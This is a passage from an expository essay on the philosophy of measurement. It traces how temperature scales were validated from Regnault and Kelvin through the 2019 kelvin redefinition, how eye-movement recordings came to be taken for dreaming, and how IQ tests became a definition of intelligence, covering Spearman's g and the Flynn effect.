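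Air thermometers agreed with each other much more closely. Regnault filled two with air at different densities, giving pressures of about 763 and 583 millimetres of mercury at the freezing point. At the hottest point in his series, they read 339.68° and 339.39°. But not every gas gave the same readings as air. A thermometer filled with sulphur dioxide, which Thomson called sulphurous acid, read nearly 3 degrees below the air thermometer at around 320°.

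The test needs almost no theory of heat, only what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has no more than one value in a given situation. The lukewarm bowl example relied on the same principle, since the water can't have two temperatures even if it feels different to each hand. Regnault did use mercury thermometers inside his air apparatus to measure the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes, but the tubes held so little air that an error there hardly affected the result.

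Regnault could easily have failed to reach a verdict. He would have had nothing to recommend if no type of thermometer had been comparable, and no reason to choose if several types had been comparable but differed from one another. He also couldn't rule out that some further variation would have made air thermometers disagree with each other. As Granados Mateo puts it, he showed that the air thermometer behaved more consistently than its rivals, not that it was ultimately correct.

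Comparability is a kind of reliability, so it doesn't establish validity. If Regnault had relabelled the scale on every air thermometer, so that 50 became 60 and 80 became 85, the thermometers would have agreed with one another just as closely. His test could therefore identify a reliable instrument, but it could not show whether air expands evenly.

### Kelvin's heat engine

Thomson admired Regnault's work but thought it left temperature without a proper definition. The air scale still depended on one substance, so he regarded it as "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference", though close enough for practical use. He wanted a scale that would be the same whatever substance the thermometer contained.

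He found one in Sadi Carnot's theory of engines. A Carnot engine is an imaginary engine without friction or leaks that takes in heat from a hot body, does work, and gives out heat to a cold one. Carnot had argued that the work it gets from a unit of heat depends only on the temperatures of the two bodies, not on whether the engine runs on steam, air or anything else. In 1848 Thomson proposed defining the degree so that a Carnot engine working between two bodies one degree apart would get the same amount of work from a unit of heat anywhere on the scale.

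Thomson soon had to revise the proposal. Carnot had assumed that all the heat passes through the engine, as water passes through a mill, and in 1848 Thomson still thought it "probably impossible" to convert heat into work. James Joule's experiments changed his mind. In 1854 Thomson defined the ratio of two temperatures as the ratio of the heat the engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other. If it takes in 373 units at the boiling point of water and gives out 273 at the freezing point, the temperatures are in the ratio 373 to 273. With 100 degrees between them, freezing must be 273 degrees above zero.

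The definitions of 1848 and 1854 are both independent of any particular substance, and they rank things from cold to hot in the same order, but they differ on which intervals are equal. The 1848 scale has no lowest temperature, because it places what Thomson called infinite cold at about −273 on the air thermometer, where the 1854 scale has its zero. Requiring a definition to be independent of substances was therefore not enough to settle which scale to use. Thomson and Joule chose the 1854 definition partly because it nearly matched the air thermometer that physicists already used, and they explained that they had found a "more convenient" assumption.

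Nobody can build a Carnot engine, so Thomson still had to connect his definition to something he could measure in a laboratory. He could show that an ideal-gas thermometer would give absolute temperature, as long as all the heat the gas absorbs while expanding at constant temperature turns into work. Real gases fall slightly short of this. He and Joule therefore forced gas through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would stay at the same temperature, but a real gas generally cools a little, and they used this cooling to calculate a correction. The corrections for air were small: at 300° above the freezing point on the absolute scale, an air thermometer would read about 299.6°.

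### Using a rough standard to build a better one

Thomson and Joule needed thermometers to measure the cooling, so they were correcting the air thermometer with the help of readings that had not yet been corrected. In NYU's account, a method developed by Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier in 1887 makes the circle explicit:

1. Assume that air-thermometer readings are close to absolute temperatures.
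2. Use those readings to estimate how far air departs from an ideal gas.
3. Recalibrate the air thermometer to remove the departure.
4. Repeat, using the recalibrated readings in place of the old ones.

Their estimate of the departure was 0.001173 × (p/p₀) × (T₀/T)³, where p is the pressure of the gas, T its absolute temperature, p₀ standard pressure and T₀ the absolute temperature of melting ice. At 300°C and standard pressure, this comes to about 0.00013. Putting in a temperature that is wrong by 0.4 degrees changes the estimate by about a fifth of one per cent and the corrected temperature by less than 0.0002 degrees, so starting with a slightly wrong thermometer does little harm.

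This won't happen with every circle. If the estimated correction were large, or very sensitive to the temperature put in, repeating the steps might make the error grow. Chang notes that, in principle, someone has to show that the corrections keep shrinking, not just that one of them is small. This has to hold for every gas, because absolute temperature is supposed to be independent of the gas.

Chang calls the general process epistemic iteration. People build a new standard using an old one they know to be imperfect, then use the new standard to correct the old. They used touch to choose thermoscopes and thermoscopes to choose fixed points. Physicists then used thermometers made with those fixed points to work out the theory that corrected thermometers. Nobody proved that each step was right before taking it. Chang thinks such proof is impossible, and unnecessary as long as each stage leads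 to improvements.

Iteration also explains how people can use a new instrument to correct an earlier one and still be measuring the same thing. Someone who learned "hot" from fires and ice can accept a thermometer reading that shows a cave is colder than it feels, because the thermometer still gives high readings for fires and low readings for ice. If it had given low readings for fires, people would have concluded that it was broken or that it measured something else.

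### An official scale that can be wrong

Metrologists, the scientists responsible for measurement standards, have since found a practical way to keep the definition of temperature separate from the procedures used to measure it. Carnot engines don't exist, and measuring thermodynamic temperature (the modern name for Thomson's absolute temperature) directly is slow and difficult, so most laboratories rely on the International Temperature Scale of 1990. This scale assigns temperatures to reproducible events, such as the freezing of pure metals, and specifies how to measure temperatures between them.

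According to the *Mise en pratique for the definition of the kelvin in the SI* (International Bureau of Weights and Measures, 2019), laboratories treat these assigned values as exact while the scale is in force, even if later research shows that they are biased. This would be strict operationalism, except that the scale's readings have their own symbol, T₉₀, to distinguish them from thermodynamic temperature, T. A laboratory can follow the procedure perfectly and get the correct T₉₀ but still be slightly wrong about T.

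Schooley (1990), in *NBS/NIST Gas Thermometry From 0 to 660 °C*, reports that American gas thermometer measurements were the first to show the "surprisingly large inaccuracy" of the 1968 international scale above 0°C. *The Kelvin and Temperature Measurements* describes how researchers can measure the difference between thermodynamic temperature (T) and temperature on the 1990 international scale (T₉₀), and use it to improve future scales.

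Until 2019 the kelvin, the unit of temperature, was defined as 1/273.16 of the temperature of water's triple point, the one condition in which ice, liquid water and vapour can exist together. *Measurement of the Universal Gas Constant R Using a Spherical Acoustic Resonator* explains that metrologists chose water because they could reproduce its triple point far more precisely than they could measure the energy of molecules. Because the definition fixed the triple point at 273.16 K, no experiment could have shown it to be anything else, just as no measurement could have shown the standard metre bar to be the wrong length while it defined the metre.

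Since 20 May 2019, the definition has instead fixed the Boltzmann constant, which converts temperature into energy, at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The triple point must now be measured. Its best value is still 273.16 K, but it now has an uncertainty of about 0.0001 K, because the uncertainty that was in the constant has moved to the triple point. BIPM says the new definition does not imply any particular experiment. A laboratory can use the speed of sound in a gas, for example, or the light from a glowing cavity, as long as it can trace the result to the fixed constants.

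The committee in charge wanted different methods to agree before it fixed the constant's measured value by definition. According to Fischer (2018), it required measurements from at least two fundamentally different methods, each with an uncertainty below three parts per million, and a combined value with an uncertainty below one part per million.

### Frozen mercury and Wedgwood's rivals

Using different kinds of methods is most clearly valuable at temperatures where the usual thermometer stops working. In Siberia in the 1730s, the mercury in the naturalist Johann Gmelin's thermometer froze, and the reading fell to −120°F, which was far too low. Gmelin trusted the reading because a thermometer was "not subject to the same deception as the senses". The senses can mislead in extreme cold, but that did not show that his thermometer still worked there.

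Another mercury thermometer might have misled him in the same way. In 1837, the physicist Claude Pouillet made a better check using other kinds of thermometer. He compared an air thermometer with a thermocouple, which infers temperature from the electric current across a heated or cooled junction of two metals. The two agreed down to the temperature of a very cold paste of dry ice, so he used the thermocouple to put the freezing point of mercury at −40.5°C. Six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of that.

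Josiah Wedgwood's critics also rejected his clay thermometer because other methods agreed with each other and not with it. They measured the heat of furnaces by the expansion of platinum, by the amount of ice that a hot object melted, by how long it took to cool, and by the expansion of air. Each method relied on an unproven assumption, such as that platinum expands evenly. Chang judges that each was "as poorly established as Wedgwood's own", and that their main strength was their agreement. For the melting point of silver, most of them gave figures between about 1,700 and 2,200°F, less than half of Wedgwood's figure.

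### Does agreement justify a measurement, or reveal a cause?

Chang argues that agreement itself justifies the methods. We have access to temperature only through our instruments and theories, so we can never compare a reading with the true value. We can only ask whether a new method makes our practice as a whole more consistent, more precise or wider in range. Chang borrows Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, plank by plank, because they have no dry dock. Isaac calls this view "progressive coherentism" and quotes Chang's claim that truth as correspondence to reality "is beyond our reach".

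A body of beliefs can be consistent and still be false. Astrologers could compare horoscopes, drop whichever methods gave unusual answers, and end up agreeing closely. Chang would reply that progress requires more than consistency, since better thermometers also helped people make new discoveries and correct old errors. But this raises the question of why some consistent practices succeed in this way and others don't.

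There is an alternative reading on which agreement is evidence of a common cause. It goes roughly like this:

1. Air, alcohol and a thermocouple respond to heating by different mechanisms.
2. If each were tracking a different property, it would be a coincidence for their readings to match across many situations.
3. If one property affects all of them, we should expect their readings to match.

Conclusion: agreement among unlike instruments is evidence that there is one property, and that property deserves the name "temperature".

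This explains why Pouillet's alcohol thermometers and thermocouple were better evidence together than a hundred mercury tubes would have been. It also explains why agreement between thermometers at 0 and 100 should count for little, since their makers calibrate them at those points. If researchers keep adjusting an instrument until it matches the others, the match is not independent support for it. Two properties can rise and fall together in every case anyone has tried and then diverge in a new one, so agreement over a wide range is better evidence than very close agreement over a narrow one.

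Isaac accepts that measurement develops in loops, but argues that choice and convention can't make repeated readings cluster ever more tightly unless something in the world is stable. When methods with different theoretical assumptions converge on the same precise value, he thinks they reveal a real fixed point, whatever later theories say about its nature. His best example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin measured it from the jostling of tiny grains, and got a value similar to the one Robert Millikan got from the charge on drops of oil, even though the same jostling was only a nuisance in Millikan's experiment.

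The two readings differ most over what iteration approaches. Chang holds that the "real" values of absolute temperature come into being only when someone successfully connects the abstract concept to physical operations. That is plausible for the numbers, since Thomson could have kept his 1848 scale, but much less plausible for the heat itself. Lead melted at a lower temperature than copper before anyone had a thermometer, and either of Thomson's scales would put them in the same order. The common-cause reading is compatible with everything Chang says about the history, and it explains why the agreement he values was worth seeking. It therefore seems the better of the two, although it shows only that a single cause is probable.

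### One quantity, as it turned out

Temperature was a fortunate case because what is now called the zeroth law of thermodynamics makes it measurable (Rudnyi, 2025, *The Problem of Coordination*). Two objects left in contact eventually reach a balance. If each separately balances with a thermometer at the same reading, they will also balance with each other. One number is therefore enough to predict which way heat will flow between any two objects, whatever they are made of.

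When people were choosing between melting butter and boiling water as a fixed point for thermometers, nobody could have known that temperature would turn out to be a single quantity. The everyday idea of heat covered more than one thing. A bathtub of lukewarm water holds more heat than a cup of boiling tea, though its temperature is lower, and thermometers helped physicists separate the two ideas. A metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature because it draws heat from the hand faster. Once the amount of heat and the rate of its flow were set aside, a single quantity remained, with simple links to expansion, melting, pressure and the efficiency of engines. It could have turned out to be several quantities that rise and fall together in a kitchen but not in a furnace.

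How good the weather is isn't a single property, since a farmer in a drought wants rain and a holidaymaker doesn't. But suppose people had tried to measure it. In one town, the readings from sunshine recorders, rain gauges and barometers might agree well enough to suggest a single quantity, and the townspeople could spend a century making each instrument more precise and correcting one against another. Their first few decades of work would have looked much like the early history of the thermometer.

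## What happened when eye movements were taken as the sign of dreaming?

In the 1950s, sleep researchers began to judge whether a person was dreaming from electrical recordings of the eyes and brain, rather than from what the person said on waking. This was like replacing touch with thermometers to judge temperature, a change nobody has had to reverse. Many researchers relied on the recordings for about forty years. Others kept waking people and asking them, and their results eventually showed that the recordings missed a large share of dreams.

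### Fifty awakenings in Chicago

Asking people in the morning is a poor way to study dreams, because people forget most of their dreams and can't say when in the night one occurred. Scientists didn't expect to learn much from the sleeping brain either. They assumed it switched off, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Stubborn Scientist Who Unraveled A Mystery of the Night*.

Eugene Aserinsky, a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, noticed that sleepers' eyes sometimes made quick, jerky movements. He guessed that the sleepers were looking at the images in a dream. To test this, he and his supervisor, Nathaniel Kleitman, woke ten people at different points in their sleep (Aserinsky and Kleitman, 1953). The sleepers reported a detailed dream in 20 of the 27 awakenings made while their eyes were moving (about 75%), but in only 2 of the 23 made after their eyes had been still for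 at least half an hour (9%). The researchers used brain waves to match the depth of sleep in the two conditions as closely as they could, so deeper sleep probably doesn't explain the difference.

They concluded that they had "the means of determining the incidence and duration of periods of dreaming". That claim goes well beyond the finding that people report more dreams when woken during eye movements. In their all-night recordings, a period of eye movements lasted 20 minutes on average, so by their method a sleeper with three such periods had dreamed for about an hour, even if the sleeper remembered nothing in the morning.

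### The man on the ladders

Researchers named this stage rapid eye movement sleep, or REM sleep. It takes up about a fifth of the night. Most of the rest is lighter sleep, called stage 2, and deep slow-wave sleep.

Kleitman and another of his students, William Dement, published a second experiment in 1957. They got dream reports from 80% of awakenings in REM sleep and 7% of awakenings outside it. The psychologist Jacques Montangero describes the experiment in *Dreaming and REM sleep, history and current conceptions* (2018). He is a critic of the REM view and calls its long survival a "scientific denial", so his history is partly an argument against that view.

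They also made two stricter checks. They woke people after either 5 or 15 minutes of REM sleep and asked which it had been, and people usually answered correctly. They then compared the direction of the eye movements with the content of the dreams. One man, woken after a minute of vertical movements, said he had been dreaming of climbing ladders and looking up and down.

The ladder dream could be much better evidence than the percentages. A sleeper who wanted to please the experimenters could have invented a dream, but he would not have known which way his eyes had been moving. But there were very few clear cases of vertical or horizontal movement. Moskowitz and Berger reviewed these experiments in 1969, found weaknesses in the method, and concluded that other researchers could not reproduce the results.

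The percentages also had a narrow basis. Nine people took part, but almost all the reports came from five of them, and the only confirmation at that point came from the laboratory that had proposed the idea. Many later laboratories also found that people report dreams more often after REM sleep, but the early result was weak evidence for using eye movements to decide whether someone had dreamed.

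### What counted as a dream

People woken outside REM sleep described thoughts and images to Dement and Kleitman more than 7% of the time, but the researchers did not count descriptions as dreams if they judged them incoherent or short on detail. They needed some criterion, since someone who wakes up thinking about a dentist's appointment may not have been dreaming. But coherence is a strange requirement. Later researchers, including Allan Hobson of Harvard, treated bizarre and disconnected events as typical of dreams. Dement and Kleitman could therefore have excluded a report for being muddled when Hobson would have taken the same quality as a sign of dreaming.

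Some reports from outside REM sleep were too detailed to leave out. Dement and Kleitman suggested that these sleepers were remembering a dream from an earlier REM period. In 20 to 25% of awakenings from REM sleep, people remembered nothing, and Dement and Kleitman concluded that these people had dreamed and forgotten it. But they concluded that people who woke from other stages and remembered nothing had not dreamed.

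| | Sleeper describes a dream | Sleeper remembers nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Woken from REM sleep | Was dreaming | Was dreaming, but forgot |
| Woken from another stage | Is remembering an earlier REM dream | Was not dreaming |

Each of these explanations could be true of a particular sleeper. But if researchers always apply all four, nothing a sleeper says can count against the recording, and eye movements change from a symptom of dreaming to the criterion for it.

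The researchers' vocabulary changed too. Dement's 1960 paper "The effect of dream deprivation" was about people he had deprived of REM sleep. Readers could easily conclude that these people had stopped dreaming, though they may have had plenty of dreams in other stages of sleep. The French physiologist Michel Jouvet later wrote of "sleep" and "dream" as two separate states, using "dream" to mean REM sleep.

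Some of the new claims were about animals and infants, who cannot report their dreams. Jouvet and Jouvet (1963) begin *A Study of the Neurophysiological Mechanisms of Dreaming* by admitting that a dream can be detected only through the brief memory it leaves, then turn to recordings from cats. According to Montangero, some professors taught that infants dream for 15 hours a day, because infants spend about that long in a kind of sleep that resembles REM sleep. The psychologist David Foulkes later studied children's dream reports and found that dreaming seems to develop gradually, along with the ability to picture things in space. Other researchers have questioned this finding, but it makes 15 hours of infant dreaming hard to believe.

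### Reports from the rest of the night

The first contrary evidence came from a 1959 study with a different aim. Goodenough and colleagues wanted to know whether people who claim never to dream have REM periods like everyone else. When they woke their volunteers outside REM sleep, they got dream reports 34% of the time, and 53% of the time from people who often remembered dreams. Goodenough's group accepted the Chicago explanation that these reports were memories of REM dreams.

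In 1962, Foulkes tried to find the moment when a dream begins. He expected people to start dreaming only once a REM period was under way, but at least half of them reported dreams when he woke them just before one. He woke them earlier and earlier, but never found a point at which the dreams stopped. In 200 awakenings of 56 people, he got dream reports from 54% of those outside REM sleep, even after leaving out about a quarter of the reports because they might be mere thoughts. Allan Rechtschaffen, a respected sleep physiologist, then ran a study with him, which confirmed that such reports were much more common than the Chicago group had claimed.

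Montangero took 21 studies that Hobson's group had listed and sorted them by date:

| Studies | Awakenings | Average rate of dream reports outside REM sleep |
|---|---|---|
| 4 by the Chicago group and colleagues, 1950s | 224 | 4.5% |
| 11 by other researchers, 1960s | 1,401 | 38% |
| 6 by other researchers, 1979 to 1998 | 643 | 67% |

Part of the increase must come from researchers accepting more kinds of report, since people presumably did not start dreaming fifteen times as much. The figures in the table are therefore not directly comparable. But a looser definition can't be the whole explanation, because Foulkes got 54% with a fairly strict one.

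According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015), a 2000 review by Tore Nielsen puts the average rate at 43% outside REM sleep, which is lower than in Montangero's last row, and 81.9% within it. Montangero objects that Nielsen included the Chicago results, which nobody else could reproduce. Their disagreement hardly affects whether eye movements can tell us when people dream, because REM sleep is only a fifth of the night, and even a moderate rate of dreaming in the other four fifths produces many dreams. If researchers woke people at random moments, about a quarter of the dream reports would come from outside REM sleep on the 1957 figures, and about two thirds on Nielsen's.

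### Were they really dreams?

One reply from defenders of the REM view suggested that people who reported dreams from non-REM sleep were remembering earlier REM dreams. Researchers could test this, because people go through other stages of sleep before their first REM period of the night. If the hypothesis were right, they should have no dreams to report then, but they do report them. Hobson also noted that within five minutes of the end of a REM period, the rate of dream reports falls to the usual rate for non-REM sleep. If people were remembering earlier dreams, we would expect the rate to fall more gradually.

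Another reply was that reports from other stages were short, dull and more like thinking. They are shorter on average, but when John Antrobus compared reports of similar length in 1983, he found no significant difference in content. In a report Montangero cites from stage 2 (non-REM) sleep, collected at four in the morning, the dreamer was at an exhibition where visitors could press on a painting they disliked and another would rise in its place. Unknown relatives then appeared and rushed about complaining that everything was unprofitable. His example from REM sleep is a short conversation with a friend about exam grades.

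Montangero picked these examples to make his point. If REM dreams really are longer and richer, comparing reports of equal length also removes part of the difference that researchers are trying to measure. Antrobus thought that longer reports reflect better memory of the dream, but they might also reflect a longer dream. A 1996 study controlled for length and still found some differences in bizarreness and visual imagery. So REM dreams may well be more vivid on average, but that wouldn't imply that people dream only in REM sleep.

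A more radical reply was that dream reports are unreliable, because people may invent them as they wake. There is some evidence against this. Sudden awakenings produce longer and richer reports than gradual ones, the opposite of what we would expect if people made up dreams while slowly waking. Also, when experimenters play a sound or touch sleepers up to three minutes before waking them, some report dreams that include it.

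But this reply has a bigger problem, as Montangero points out. The only reason to connect eye movements with dreaming was that people woken from REM sleep reported dreams. If the reports are worthless, so is the 1953 experiment. A defender of the REM view could consistently argue that reports are less reliable after non-REM sleep, but that would need evidence other than the reports' disagreement with the recording.

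In the last reply, in 2000, Nielsen suggested that "covert" REM processes might occur during other stages of sleep and produce the dreams that occur in them. Sutton, in *Dreaming*, quotes Hobson's approving comment that "all sleep is REM sleep (more or less)". The idea might be useful if researchers could identify these processes without relying on dream reports. Otherwise, it preserves the link between REM sleep and dreaming but makes it uninformative, because if all sleep is REM sleep, researchers can't use REM sleep to tell whether someone is dreaming.

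Hobson's group accepted in 2001 that the evidence had disproved the original view that REM sleep and dreaming were equivalent. Others changed their minds more slowly or not at all. In an undated interview with Sleep Review, Dement still put the rate of dream reports from non-REM sleep at no more than 10%. Montangero's word "denial" is too strong for the whole field, since Rechtschaffen had acknowledged dreaming outside REM sleep in 1967 and Hobson had done so in 1988. But in 2002 Hobson was still explaining dreams by features peculiar to REM sleep. Those features can't be the general explanation if similar dreams occur when the brain is in a quite different state.

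### Brain injuries and a new recording

Evidence from brain injuries does not depend on what counts as a dream in a sleep laboratory. In work summarised in 2000, the neuropsychologist Mark Solms asked 361 patients and comparison subjects about their dreams and reviewed older case reports, some from the nineteenth century. He found two large groups of patients who said they had stopped dreaming but who still had normal REM sleep. One group had damage near the junction of the parietal, temporal and occipital lobes, towards the back of the brain. The other had damage low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Other patients reportedly continued to dream after losing REM sleep through brainstem damage, although Sutton calls the evidence for this "sketchy".

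Solms concluded that REM sleep is neither necessary nor sufficient for dreaming. The laboratory studies had already given good reason to think it isn't necessary. The main evidence that it isn't sufficient comes from his patients, and that evidence is somewhat weaker, because a patient who says she no longer dreams may still dream but not remember it.

Researchers have since looked for a better physiological sign. Siclari and colleagues (2017) recorded brain activity from 256 points on the scalp and woke people from REM and non-REM sleep. People were more likely to recall a dream if slow brain waves had been weaker over an area towards the back of the head. This was true in REM sleep, stage 2 and deep sleep, so the sign may help explain why people sometimes report dreams from every stage.

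Researchers could easily repeat the old mistake with the new recording by deciding that anyone with weak slow waves in this area must be dreaming. According to Montangero, most are now more careful and describe their results as findings about dream recall. But they have not agreed on what dreaming is. Some use the word for any mental activity during sleep, and others only for the experience of being in a world where things happen. No recording could settle this disagreement, because researchers have to decide which reports count as dreams before they can look for a recording that goes with them.

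### Malcolm and Putnam on the new test

The philosopher Norman Malcolm objected to the REM test in 1959, before most of this evidence existed. He argued that our only criterion for saying someone dreamed is that he wakes with the impression of having dreamed and tells us about it. A physiologist who wants to show that eye movements go with dreaming must use this criterion to find out who dreamed. If she later says that a man dreamed because he had the eye movements, even though he woke with no impression of a dream, she is using a different criterion. Malcolm concluded that she has brought in a new concept of dreaming under the old name.

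Malcolm's view of dreams was stranger than this argument requires. He denied that a dream report describes thoughts and feelings the sleeper had. A man who climbs a mountain in a dream hasn't necessarily climbed one while asleep, and Malcolm thought that a man who is frightened in a dream hasn't necessarily felt fear while asleep either. In *The concept of dreaming*, Chappell (1963) considered Malcolm's most paradoxical claim to be that we get the concept of dreaming "not from dreaming, but from descriptions of dreams".

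Hilary Putnam replied to Malcolm in 1962 with the example of multiple sclerosis (summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Dreaming*). The disease is hard to diagnose because its symptoms resemble those of other diseases and few patients have all of them. Suppose neurologists come to believe that a certain virus causes it. On Malcolm's account, they would then have a new concept and no longer be talking about multiple sclerosis. Putnam thought it much more natural to say that they had learned something about the disease they had been treating all along. This fits his causal account of reference, on which a word can keep referring to the same thing while the tests for that thing change.

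Two other critics, Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor, argued in 1965 that we don't need a strict criterion for dreaming. They said we judge claims about dreaming by how simple and plausible the whole explanation is and how well it predicts. On this view, eye movements could be evidence of a forgotten dream without being part of what "dreaming" means.

Malcolm was right that some physiologists had begun to use "dreaming" in a new way. When they said that a cat was dreaming, for example, they could not have been relying on a report from the cat. But he also thought that anyone who used a physiological test for dreaming was bound to change the word's meaning, and the response to Foulkes's results counts against this. When Foulkes presented dream reports from outside REM sleep at a meeting of sleep researchers, the audience was surprised and sceptical. If they had taken "dreaming" to mean REM sleep,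 the results should not have surprised them, because reports from another stage would have had nothing to do with dreaming. They doubted him because they still took a dream report as evidence of a dream.

Putnam can explain this better, since on his view the researchers had been asking about the same thing throughout and had been wrong about it. But his example favors his view, because it is easy to assume that the neurologists have found the right virus. If they began to see patients with every symptom but no virus, and healthy people who carry the virus, they ought to conclude that they were wrong about the cause. But they could instead decide that the first group has a disease that imitates multiple sclerosis and the second has a silent form of it, and then they might never discover their mistake. Defenders of the REM view came close to doing this when they attributed some dream reports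 to memory and some failures to report a dream to forgetting.

So Putnam gives the better account of what "dreaming" meant, but his account doesn't imply that anyone will notice when a test is wrong. In this case people noticed because Foulkes and others kept waking sleepers at times when the theory predicted they would have nothing to report.

### Signals from sleeping people

Malcolm also argued that communicating with a sleeping person is logically impossible. If someone says "I am asleep" and is aware of saying it, he is awake, and if he mumbles the words without being aware of them, he isn't asserting anything.

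Some people do communicate while asleep, however. In a lucid dream, the dreamer knows she is dreaming. Most of her muscles are limp during REM sleep, but she can still move her eyes. Hearne (1978) and LaBerge and colleagues (1981) therefore had lucid dreamers signal with their eyes (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A dreamer agrees beforehand to look right, left, right and left once she realises she is dreaming. Researchers can see the pattern clearly on the recording, and she confirms after waking that she meant to send it. In 2021, Baird and colleagues reported that lucid dreamers could respond to sounds, and Konkoly and colleagues reported that some could answer simple sums.

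Malcolm could reply that these lucid dreamers were not fully asleep, as he said of sleepers who hear thunder and dream of it. But lucid dreamers have the limp muscles and brain waves of REM sleep, and they say afterwards that they were asleep. If he insisted that they must have been awake because they communicated, he would be using "asleep" to mean "unable to communicate". His claim would then be true by definition, but it would no longer be about sleep as most people understand it.

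These experiments use the same kind of eye recording as Aserinsky and Kleitman, who had to guess in 1953 what the movements meant. Researchers don't have to guess what a lucid dreamer's signals mean, because they agree on them in advance, and an unusual sequence is unlikely to occur by chance at the right moment. Dreamers can also signal when they start and finish a task, such as counting. Erlacher and colleagues (2014) found that some actions take slightly longer in dreams than in waking life. This is hard to reconcile with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that a whole dream might enter memory in an instant on waking.

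Lucid dreams are a special case, so they can't show that every dream report describes an experience during sleep, or that ordinary rapid eye movements follow the images in a dream. LaBerge and colleagues (2018) found that when lucid dreamers deliberately track a moving object in a dream, their eyes move smoothly, as people's eyes do when they watch a real one. But the dreamers' eyes may not be following anything when they dart about at other times.

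Conduit and colleagues (2004) used a similar signal to test how much sleepers forget. They trained people to move their eyes when they heard a certain sound, played it while they slept, and woke them shortly after they responded. People woken from REM sleep always remembered the sound and the signal. People woken from stage 2 remembered them only 65% of the time, even though they had just responded. Some of the forgotten responses may have been automatic, with no experience to remember. If they weren't, people forget more when they wake from stage 2, and Dement and Kleitman were wrong to treat a failure to recall a dream outside REM sleep as a sign that there had been none.

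## What changes when a test becomes the definition of intelligence or of a disease?

Sleep researchers never announced that "dreaming" would now mean REM sleep, but some psychologists who study intelligence and some neurologists who study Alzheimer's disease proposed new definitions in print. Others in their fields objected, so we can look at the reasons on each side.

### "Intelligence is what the tests test"

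During the First World War, the United States Army gave intelligence tests to its recruits, and psychologists afterwards put the average American's "mental age" at about fourteen. The journalist Walter Lippmann attacked the tests in a series of magazine articles. In one of them, *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922), he warned that people mistake a test for a measure like a foot rule because its results are numbers. He thought intelligence was quite different from length and weight, which we have learned to isolate whether we find them in soldiers or in bricks.

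In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring proposed in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that psychologists begin by defining measurable intelligence as whatever ability lets people score well on the tests. His proposal resembled the operationalism of Bridgman's book, published four years later, but was more modest. He called the definition narrow, expected later research to extend it, and wished psychologists had chosen a more technical word than "intelligence". He mostly used the definition to challenge exaggerated claims about the army test results. He argued that "mental growth" stopped at fourteen only in whatever the tests measured, since skill and knowledge presumably keep growing throughout adult life. Some competent army surgeons also had low scores, which Boring did not consider a reason to doubt their surgical skill.

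Boring didn't keep to his definition of intelligence as whatever the tests test. When critics complained that the tests penalised people who worked slowly but accurately, he replied that intelligence is like power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, so slow workers have less of it. But the tests rewarded speed because their makers had set time limits. His definition rules out the complaint that the tests measure the wrong thing, and the comparison with power makes a consequence of that definition and the time limits look like a discovery about slow workers.

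### Where the general factor comes from

Boring thought the tests measured one thing because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. The English psychologist Charles Spearman had proposed in 1904 that a single general factor, which he called *g*, explained this pattern. He worked from correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect one.

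Suppose that scores for vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.72, vocabulary and puzzles at 0.63, and arithmetic and puzzles at 0.56. The calculation then goes like this:

1. Assume that each score depends partly on *g* and partly on an ability special to that test, and that the special abilities are unrelated to *g* and to each other.
2. It follows that the correlation between two tests is the product of their "loadings", where a test's loading is its own correlation with *g*.
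3. The square of vocabulary's loading is therefore 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56, or 0.81, so its loading is 0.9. The same method gives 0.8 for arithmetic and 0.7 for puzzles.

To estimate one person's *g*, a psychologist adds up the person's scores and gives more weight to tests with high loadings.

We can usually find loadings that fit three positive correlations, so three tests can't show that the assumption in step 1 is right. A fourth test could show that it is wrong. If scores for copying shapes correlate with vocabulary at 0.54, their loading must be 0.6, and they should correlate with arithmetic at 0.48 and with puzzles at 0.42. Real batteries often don't fit this pattern. For example, two verbal tests may correlate more than *g* predicts. When the pattern doesn't fit, psychologists add narrower factors alongside *g*.

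The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused Spearman and his followers of reification, treating an abstraction as a thing. The Ideas Letter's *Reify This* (2026), a polemical essay on AI research, summarises the charge. Spearman's school condensed a table of correlations into one number, decided that the number stood for something in the head, and then used that thing to explain the correlations. Gould added that anyone can extract a factor from any set of measurements, and the essay gives oak trees, boat speeds and cat whiskers as examples. That is true, but a factor taken from unrelated measurements would account for very little of the variation in most of them. Researchers found empirically that mental tests nearly always correlate positively.

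The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made a better objection in 1916. He supposed that the mind has thousands of small, unrelated abilities and that each test draws on a random share of them. If vocabulary draws on 81% and arithmetic on 64%, they share about 52% of all the abilities. Dividing that overlap by the square root of 0.81 × 0.64 gives a correlation of 0.72, the same as before, although this mind has no general ability. If puzzles draw on 49%, the other correlations match too. We therefore can't tell from the table of correlations whether *g* is a single cause or a summary of many. Researchers would need other evidence, such as finding something that changes *g* and nothing else.

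### Fourteen points in 46 years

An IQ of 100 is defined as the average score of a reference sample, and publishers draw a new sample every few decades. The political scientist James Flynn found that people who took both an older and a newer test scored higher relative to the older sample. In 1984 he reported that Americans had gained nearly 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or about three points a decade. Three years later he reported gains of 5 to 25 points in a single generation across 14 countries.

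If intelligence is whatever IQ tests measure, then a rise in scores of three points a decade means people became more intelligent at that rate. The rise comes to 30 points in a century, so the average person at the start would score about 70 by the standards of the end, which is around the usual threshold for intellectual disability. But those people ran farms and railways. Flynn concluded in 1987 that the tests measure something only weakly linked to intelligence.

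Others have replied that much of the gain is real. Over the same period, children grew taller as their diet and health improved, and they spent longer at school, so their intelligence in the everyday sense may well have risen too. But the gains were large on abstract puzzles and on questions about what two things have in common, and small on vocabulary and arithmetic. Flynn later suggested that people had become used to sorting the world into abstract categories. Asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, someone in 1900 might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, but the expected answer was that both are mammals. On this account, people gained a real skill that is only part of intelligence.

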